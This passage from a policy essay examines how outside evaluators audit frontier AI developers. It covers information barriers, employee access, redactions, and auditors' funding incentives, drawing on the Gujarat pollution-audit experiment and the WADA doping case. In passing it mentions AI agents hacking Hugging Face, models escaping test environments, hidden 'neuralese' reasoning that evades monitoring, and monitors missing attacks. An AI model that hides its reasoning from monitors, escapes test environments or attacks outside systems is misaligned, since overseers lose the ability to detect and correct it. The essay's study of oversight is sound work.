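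Withholding a model's architecture also makes its safety harder to evaluate. Some designs might let a model reason at length in its internal numbers, sometimes called "neuralese", instead of in words that people can monitor. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the researcher Mikita Balesni, who considers a proposal to avoid neuralese one of the industry's most important steps for lowering the risk of human extinction. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture has to rule out hidden reasoning by experiment or take the company's word.

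METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the information barriers it relies on for what it does see. Its policy sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". When a company provides an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers. They also work on a private copy of METR's analysis code, so that colleagues cannot infer anything from their changes.

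Most of the other rules deal with accidental disclosure. A calendar entry on a meeting-room display can reveal a client. Truthfully denying that METR has access to one company's model can also do so, because it narrows down whose model METR does have. Staff may not comment on companies from private knowledge, and METR warns them against betting on public prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of. New employees practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

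METR published this description eight months before it announced the team at Anthropic, and much of it concerns models that METR tests through its own systems. Those systems can stop a colleague from opening a file. But an embedded researcher learns mainly by reading and talking, and access controls can't keep that person from remembering a conversation when they start work at another company. Outsiders may also try to break in. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers in 2026 stole a key that METR used to reach public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

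OpenAI used physical barriers in an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that staff accompanied both researchers on site and that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". These measures protect files well but do little to stop researchers from taking away what they remember. A rule against working for two companies at once, which Reuters described as under discussion, would address that risk better, at least while it was in force.

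Strict barriers also make it harder to hold rivals to one standard. Suppose one METR team finds that Anthropic's monitors miss one attack in ten, and another finds that OpenAI's miss one in five. OpenAI may have worse monitors, or the second team may have used harder attacks. Only someone who has read both sets of private evidence can tell. METR could let a senior person read both, but that person would become the most likely route for a leak. If nobody reads both, the companies learn very little about how they compare, even though METR audited them both.

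### Who may talk to the evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators things that nobody thought to write down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team. OpenAI allows Apollo to speak only to approved employees, whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest people. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

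Apollo also can't publish something merely because an employee said it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for two weeks in August, for example, Apollo can look for logs that establish this independently or ask OpenAI for an attestation, meaning a formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The attestation rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report. A rival can also put more weight on a formal statement from the company than on an anonymous remark, because the company would find it hard to disown later. A refusal to attest can be informative too. But the engineer's remark may be true but impossible to prove from the records Apollo can see. If OpenAI refused to attest to it, readers would learn only that the company had declined to confirm something, and would have to guess whether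 it was trivial or alarming.

These restrictions are the main reason critics say OpenAI has not provided what Altman promised. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked what kind of employee may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but does not think they meet the September pledge. He points out that OpenAI's announcement tied them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government, and did not mention Altman's promise.

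OpenAI says it is giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and they can use a set procedure to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. UA.News reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. But the critics have the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether the terms amount to employee-like access. Anthropic's terms, which were already public, show that a competitor in the same position could offer more.

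Who may speak to outsiders was already a bitter question by then. On 9 October OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

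Balesni's account is similar. KJZZ quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. In a letter they published on X, the three said they feared their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

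OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It first told The Wall Street Journal, whose report Mowshowitz quotes, that they had mishandled such information "outside established company procedures" and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that, after the letter appeared, OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons.

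Korbak says he received no written record, and OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private, so neither account can be checked against one. The effect on auditing depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. An engineer who has seen the company's main contact with METR lose his job over "the way he communicated" may well decide to answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. An approved list could help the people on it, who would at least know that the conversation is allowed, but not an employee outside it who has noticed a problem and would have to tell OpenAI before discussing it.

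### What an evaluator needs to hide

Evaluators also have information to protect, and they can argue for mutual privacy, in which the evaluator cannot leave with the developer's secrets and the developer cannot see the evaluator's tests, lines of inquiry or sources.

Tests are the simplest case. If a developer knows the questions before the examination, it can train the model to answer those questions well without making it any safer. It need not even intend to cheat, because old test questions can end up in training data by accident. The numbers from the previous section show how much this matters to a rival. There an impartial auditor caught 80% of violations, and a clean report raised company A's belief that company B was complying from 0.6 to 0.84. Suppose that B sees the tests beforehand and prepares for them, so that the auditor catches only 40%. The chance of a clean report if B is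 cheating rises from 0.28 to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and A's belief after the report is:

(0.6 × 0.955) / (0.6 × 0.955 + 0.4 × 0.64) ≈ 0.69

This is below A's threshold of 0.8, so A would go ahead. The auditor is as honest and skilled as before, and A has lost confidence only because B could predict what was coming.

Evaluators' lines of inquiry also need protection, because a company can usually log every document that someone opens on its laptops. If an embedded evaluator spends three days reading about one training run, the people responsible for that run could work out what the evaluator suspects and prepare an explanation or alter the records. Employees who speak to evaluators are the most exposed. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would have company employees observe embedded teams as they work, and few people would criticise their manager in front of an observer.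 The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters.

Developers can reasonably object that they would be giving outsiders access to their most valuable secrets while losing the ability to notice a theft. Evaluators' tests can also be dangerous, since models have gotten out of test environments before. A company therefore has good reason to want to know what is running on its computers.

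Both sides could accept some compromises. The developer's security staff could keep the access logs and release them to the teams under examination only if the staff suspected a leak. A developer could also hand over a whole archive of training records instead of answering requests one at a time, so that it would not learn which records the evaluator cared about. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to tell OpenAI about gaps in the data before receiving a more complete set of transcripts on the last of three visits. They got what they needed, but OpenAI learned exactly which gaps they had noticed.

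### What reaches the public

Once the evaluator has its findings, the developer's remaining power is to require redactions. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, these include customer data, legally privileged information and architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. METR has said its report will set out the scope of its work and the limits on its access.

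Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

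| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, without architecture, customer data or privileged information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Risk report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
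| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence, and Apollo can describe the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a second assessment, of monitoring | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
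| Transluce at OpenAI | Safety tests after training; in 2027, their use in release decisions | Internal resources that the assessment requires | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Training runs, analysed with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish |

After the July–August pilot, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so a rival reading the summary could not tell whether anything had been removed. They said this restriction was stricter than in some of their previous work. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

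The August report on the Hugging Face attack was published under better terms, but the evaluators, METR and Redwood, also held back voluntarily. They edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They deserve credit for admitting this, but they were still describing an auditor softening a report to protect future access, which is what a suspicious competitor would worry about.

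In November METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was developing AI. Anthropic had provided scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR concluded that development was about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

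Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR openly stated that some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk were missing. The redactions removed its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. They show how much a company may want to remove from a report by an evaluator it trusts, and they went well beyond the three categories that UA.News lists. McCandlish says that the study was separate from the embedded evaluation, so it does not show how the October terms will work.

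Of these three reports, the November one was probably missing the most important material. Readers could still interpret it more safely than the summary of the monitoring pilot, because METR told them that something was missing and roughly what it concerned. Readers have to treat every page of a report as possibly incomplete unless the evaluator has the right to announce redactions, in which case the lack of an announcement is some evidence that nothing was removed.

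### Could a rival rely on the findings?

Competing developers have let the same organisation examine them. For one exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). xAI has also given METR access, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Google, Meta and xAI have also agreed in principle to independent evaluation by signing the White House Accord, which does not specify what their evaluators should be able to see or publish.

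An auditor with access to a rival may still not examine what a developer needs to know. Suppose a company has promised to pause if its rival does, and reads these reports to find out whether the rival has stopped training a new model. Neither Apollo's four claims nor the subjects that Transluce and Goodfire are studying cover that question. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the largest run to date, whereas a promise to pause would concern the next one. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because it covers the company's practices and METR's staff could notice a large, unannounced training run.

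Timing is another weakness. If Apollo's reports appear only at the end of its four months at OpenAI, they will do little to limit how much a competitor can lose if it alone holds back.

Rival developers also lose more from the redactions than other readers do. McCandlish gave two reasons for removing so much from the November study: the information was commercially sensitive, and publishing it might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Other developers are the obvious readers for such a roadmap, but they also have the expertise to check METR's reasoning, and a shared auditor is supposed to inform their decisions. The missing analysis might have settled the matter for an engineer at OpenAI, though it would have been of little use to a member of the public who could not assess it.

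A company could get round this by letting its evaluator give competitors a confidential answer to one agreed question, such as whether it had trained any model above a certain size since a certain date. The answer would reveal almost nothing about how the models work. But the agreements of October and November are between one developer and one evaluator, so a rival cannot add a question and has no claim if the answer is wrong.

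Even if METR's findings about Anthropic persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic would have less evidence about OpenAI, because OpenAI has given none of its four evaluators access as broad as METR has at Anthropic. As with the two readers in the previous section, neither company would hold back if either had doubts about the other.

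## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which evaluators to let in, and Reuters reported that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. A company that can choose its auditor can usually also drop it. If the company also pays the auditor, the auditor may lose its income after a critical report.

Suppose an auditor has found a violation and can either report it or keep quiet. Let F be the value of what it would lose by reporting, such as future fees. Let r be the chance that someone later discovers its silence, and L what it would lose if that happened. An auditor that cared only about its own interests would keep quiet when:

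F > rL

In an invented example, a client pays $2 million a year and would stay for five years if the auditor kept silent, so F is $10 million. Exposure would cost the auditor $50 million but has only a 10% chance of happening, so rL is $5 million and the auditor is better off financially staying silent. Reporting would become the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure rose above 20%. Most auditors also care about the truth, so the formula measures how strongly they are tempted rather than predicting what they will do.

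### How payment bends findings

Audit fees are often the smaller part of the future income an auditor expects from a client. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. An AI evaluator that also sold a developer software or advice would face the same temptation.

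Koivula and Tlaie also worry about individual evaluators' shareholdings and hopes of future jobs. Many people with the skills to test frontier models have worked for a developer, and former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. A tester who owns shares in company A gains when A passes an audit and when its rival B fails, which can bias audits of both companies. Other evaluators may hope that a developer will hire them later. METR's founder Beth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, describes the pay that AI companies offer as "skyrocketing", which makes that hope harder to ignore.

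Competition between auditors can make matters worse. If clients can shop around, an auditor gains business by becoming known as lenient, and one that skips the expensive measurements can charge less. Credit ratings offer some evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

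All of this matters even if the auditor is honest. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial even if they try. It also matters if the auditor takes no money, because F can include access. A nonprofit that accepts no fees still loses something valuable if a developer refuses to show it the next model.

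Actual bias changes what an auditor reports, while perceived bias changes how much of the report a rival believes, and either can exist without the other. Company A might not have the 80% trust it needed in the earlier example if the auditor is honest but paid by B, yet it might trust a dishonest auditor that much if it doesn't know about the auditor's side contract. Disclosing payments helps readers judge an auditor but doesn't remove the auditor's temptation.

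### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect their findings comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits that Duflo and colleagues ran with the state regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent the results to the regulator.

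Plants chose and paid their own auditors, under rules that were strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

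The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
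- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges back-checked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but 59% were above it when back-checked. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

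The table shows what the estimates for all pollutants imply about a reassuring report. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. It is approximate because pollution varies and the back-checks took place on different days from the audits.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
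| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Someone who needed to be 80% sure, like company A, could have acted on a clean reading after the reform but not before it.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

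Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

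### What cannot be separated, and what may not transfer

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take higher pay without doing more work. With back-checks alone, lenient auditors would still be more likely to be rehired, and an assigned auditor would still skip tests if the fee did not cover them. In the formula, assignment and flat pay reduced F, back-checks raised r, and the bonus gave auditors more to lose.

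The evidence on two parts of the new system, the bonus and the back-checks, is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant that hired them reported more accurately at such plants, perhaps because they had learned that their reports there might be checked.

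The first difficulty in applying this to AI is measurement. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the pollutant's concentration with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for scheming, and their results can depend on how skilfully they draw out what a model can do. If two evaluators disagreed, their results would not show which was wrong, so it would be hard to base a bonus on the comparison.

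Random assignment would also work less well in AI because evaluators are few and specialised. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do much the same job, whereas SecureBio, for instance, could not stand in for METR on loss of control. If auditors were drawn at random from only two or three qualified bodies, developers would still be fairly sure whose favour to seek. Assigning a new auditor every year would also waste much of what the last one had learned about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and they would surely need time to learn a frontier developer's training systems.

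Gujarat's plants also had to submit to a regulator that could cut off their electricity, whereas developers have mostly admitted evaluators by choice. The evidence that the reform worked covers only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with auditors. Cost is less of an obstacle, since they estimate it at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of perhaps $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

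### How AI evaluators support themselves

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment for its risk assessments and no funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, including from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. A small part comes from advising the European AI Office. METR also refuses gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Barnes wrote that METR was previously open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. A rival developer would have had good reason to object to that policy, since employees often own shares in their employer.

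In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much money from donors, it does not need any developer's fees. But donors can have preferences too. If they give because they fear that humans will lose control of AI, a developer may suspect METR of looking for reasons to raise the alarm, but a rival could still believe METR's clean reports.

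Companies give METR access to their models, including large amounts of free use. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack but used about $400,000 in free credits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR disclosed the credits and could not spend them on salaries. But without them, it would have had to find $400,000 for one investigation or examine far fewer of the agents' records.

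OpenAI also chose the investigators and the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for the analysis. The company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, a compromise of its own infrastructure and its handling of the affair. The investigators refused a fee, but OpenAI still controlled both choices. A company more worried about its response than about the attack could have protected itself by setting the same limits.

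METR has openly described the concessions it makes for access. In its early 2026 assessment of four developers, it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but a rival would want to know whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. The option to withdraw silently is more worrying, because a company that disliked METR's private report could have left without the public learning that it had taken part.

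An evaluator can test a model without the developer's goodwill if anyone can download it. METR lists assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that it did without the companies' cooperation. Working this way gives METR more freedom, but a Chinese developer might complain that its American competitors got a chance to comment on their assessments and redact them while it did not.

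For-profit evaluators may have other business with the developers they evaluate. Under Anthropic's condition of independence, an evaluator should not, for example, hold Anthropic's shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Accenture, which owns Anthropic's evaluator Faculty, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and help businesses adopt it. Even if Faculty evaluated Claude for free, a harsh report could damage Accenture's other business, as a harsh audit of Enron would have damaged Arthur Andersen's consulting. However, a large firm with many clients can more easily survive losing one than a small evaluator can.

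### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a set of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. It kept most of them unpublished so that developers could not train on them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter, far more than any earlier model. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revision of its paper. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

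Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen.

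The reply was candid, but outsiders still had to rely on a verbal promise between the tester and the company under test. When Epoch ran the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's higher December result came from a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the gap did not prove that OpenAI had cheated. But few people would have suspected misconduct if OpenAI had not had special access.

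Keeping OpenAI's payment secret probably did more damage than the payment itself. Somebody had to pay mathematicians for original problems, and a contributor or competitor who knew that OpenAI was paying could have taken that into account. The hidden set was the most useful safeguard because it allowed a check that did not depend on OpenAI's promise. Epoch AI's *Support us* now discloses the partnership and says that most of the institute's funding comes from grants and donations, though it also receives money from organisations including large AI companies such as Google. Money from several rivals may calm fears that Epoch favours one of them, but it does not address any interest they share in impressive scores.

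### Other ways to choose and pay

Reformers have proposed several arrangements that would take the choice of auditor, the payment or both away from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers jointly |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, perhaps by lot | Developers, through a levy |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |
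| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium |
| Public auditing | The government | Taxpayers |

Koivula and Tlaie advocate the pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also rotate assessors who worked with only one company and provide a protected channel for reporting interference. They want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

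This would remove fees from F, but a developer could still withhold access. It could also threaten to stop contributing, which would put pressure on the whole fund instead of one auditor. Binding developers to several years of contributions, paid in advance, would weaken that threat. The developer that spent the most would be the largest funder, so smaller rivals might fear its influence. A company outside the Forum would also have little reason to trust an administrator its competitors had helped to appoint. Giving every participating rival an equal say in the appointment would reduce this distrust.

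Having a regulator assign the auditor comes closest to the Gujarat reform. A developer could reasonably object to letting an auditor it didn't choose read its training code, particularly one with links to a competitor. A compromise from commercial arbitration might work here. Each side strikes unacceptable names from a list, and the appointing body chooses from the rest. However, there are so few evaluators that two suspicious companies could easily strike everyone qualified.

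The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball have developed versions of the licensing model. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the state would set the safety outcomes it wants and license private verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand AI better than officials and can update their standards faster than a legislature.

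AI Frontiers objects that under most of these proposals the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Evidence from Gujarat strongly supports this objection, since the auditors who produced so many false reports there all had licences that the regulator could withdraw. The threat of losing a licence deters false reports only if someone is likely to catch them. Rivals would find licensing much more persuasive if the state regularly repeated some of the verifiers' tests.

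Compulsory insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments, according to AI Frontiers. An insurer that accepted a lenient audit would pay for the resulting accident, much as a careless auditor had to repay its fee in the model by Bova and colleagues. In a loose precedent, over 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie describe the association as the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

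Boiler explosions were frequent and local, so insurers could learn their cost. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the risks from advanced AI may be systemic and global, and that insurance would provide the right incentives only alongside strong liability laws. Limits on cover are a further problem. For example, a $30 million safety measure that lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1% saves society an expected $100 million. An insurer whose liability is capped at $1 billion saves an expected $10 million, so it has no financial reason to insist on the measure. Insurance also does little for companies that want to verify a pause, because B's insurer loses nothing if B secretly trains a model and no accident follows.

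A public auditor has no commercial client. UK AISI and CAISI do not need a developer's fees, and a government can in principle protect an unpopular finding. But the perceived failure of government inspections led Gujarat's High Court to introduce private auditors. Governments must also compete with AI companies for staff, and they may want their own country's developers to succeed. Two American companies could perhaps accept such favouritism from their own government, since it would benefit both.

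For companies in one country, the most promising combination seems to be paying auditors from a pooled fund and having an outside body assign them, provided that a second evaluator checks some of the work. Licensing changes too little about who hires whom, and insurers care about a different question. The pooled fund's weak point is access, which developers would have to guarantee in advance to any assigned auditor.

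### When competitors appoint an auditor together

A pooled fund would require rivals to agree with one another, and such agreements are suspect under competition law. Joint standards and testing bodies are common and usually lawful, but they can become unlawful if members use them to exclude a competitor, exchange commercially sensitive information or restrict what customers can buy.

The US Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society, a nonprofit, wrote widely used safety codes for boilers, and volunteers from industry interpreted them. An executive of the dominant maker of a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee. He helped arrange an official letter implying that a device from a smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to discourage customers. The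 court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

Something similar could happen if the largest AI developers appointed an auditor and customers came to treat its approval as essential. A newcomer might fail the audit because its model was dangerous, or because the large developers had written standards that only they could afford to meet. The auditor could also pass on information that helped members coordinate, such as a rival's launch date. Even agreeing on what to pay evaluators could cause trouble, because buyers who fix fees together may be suppressing competition for evaluators' services.

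The purpose of the audit adds to the risk, because an agreement to delay new models limits what customers can buy. Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as a particular obstacle to their coordinated pausing scheme. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit with members from civil society could help address concerns about pooled resources. This would make abuse harder but wouldn't rule it out, since the engineers' society was also a nonprofit. Public criteria, open membership and a right of appeal for excluded companies would offer more protection. A company asked to join a pause would probably also want a government to authorise the arrangement, because its lawyers might otherwise advise against joining.

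### When states pay

States cannot sue each other over a biased auditor as easily as companies can, and the largest payers may use their contributions as leverage. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) shows how this can go wrong. It oversees national anti-doping agencies and can appeal against their decisions, so each country relies on it to make sure others are not protecting their own athletes. Governments and the Olympic movement each provide half of its core funding.

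In January 2021, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a domestic competition. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had eaten contaminated food from a hotel kitchen and did not punish them. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accepted this conclusion and did not appeal. Some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported them.

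WADA defended its decision by pointing out that the amounts of the drug were tiny, that some swimmers had tested both positive and negative within a short time, and that the swimmers had stayed at the same hotel. It said that it had no evidence to disprove contamination and that its outside lawyers had advised against an appeal. Travis Tygart, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, accused WADA and the Chinese authorities of a cover-up and argued that the rules required China to suspend the swimmers provisionally and disclose the cases.

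WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review the case. He found no sign that WADA had favoured China, and he judged its decision not to appeal reasonable. This did little to satisfy American critics, who pointed out that WADA had chosen its own reviewer. Cottier may well have been right, but people who already doubted WADA had no more reason to trust the man it appointed than to trust WADA itself. Experts see the same weakness in AI evaluators picked by developers.

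In January 2025 the US government confirmed that it had not paid WADA its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million. Under WADA's statutes, this made American representatives ineligible to sit on its board or executive committee. American officials have since made payment conditional on an independent audit of the agency, while WADA maintains that it handled the case properly.

Withholding the money looks to Washington like a way to hold the agency to account, but it can look to Beijing like an attempt to buy a different verdict on Chinese athletes. Both views are reasonable, and China would now find it harder to trust any future decision in America's favour. The rule that removed the Americans from the board stops a country from running the agency while refusing to fund it, but it has a similar drawback because it also silences the member with the strongest doubts.

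WADA can survive without one government's contribution because it has many others. An AI auditor that the United States and China funded equally would lose half its budget if either stopped paying. The two governments could lower this risk by paying several years' costs into a trust before the first inspection, on terms that barred either from withdrawing money over a finding. They would also need to agree beforehand on who would review a disputed finding, because a reviewer chosen afterwards by the auditor or either government would face the same distrust that led to the review.

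## The auditor's nationality

A trust fund could prevent the US or Chinese government from cutting off an auditor's funding, but the auditor would still be based in some country and its staff would still be citizens of one. Two American companies can mostly ignore this, because they share a government. A Chinese developer that opens its systems to American evaluators, or an American one that admits Chinese evaluators, has to consider what the evaluators' government could force them to do and what they might do for it voluntarily.

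### How a home country can affect an audit

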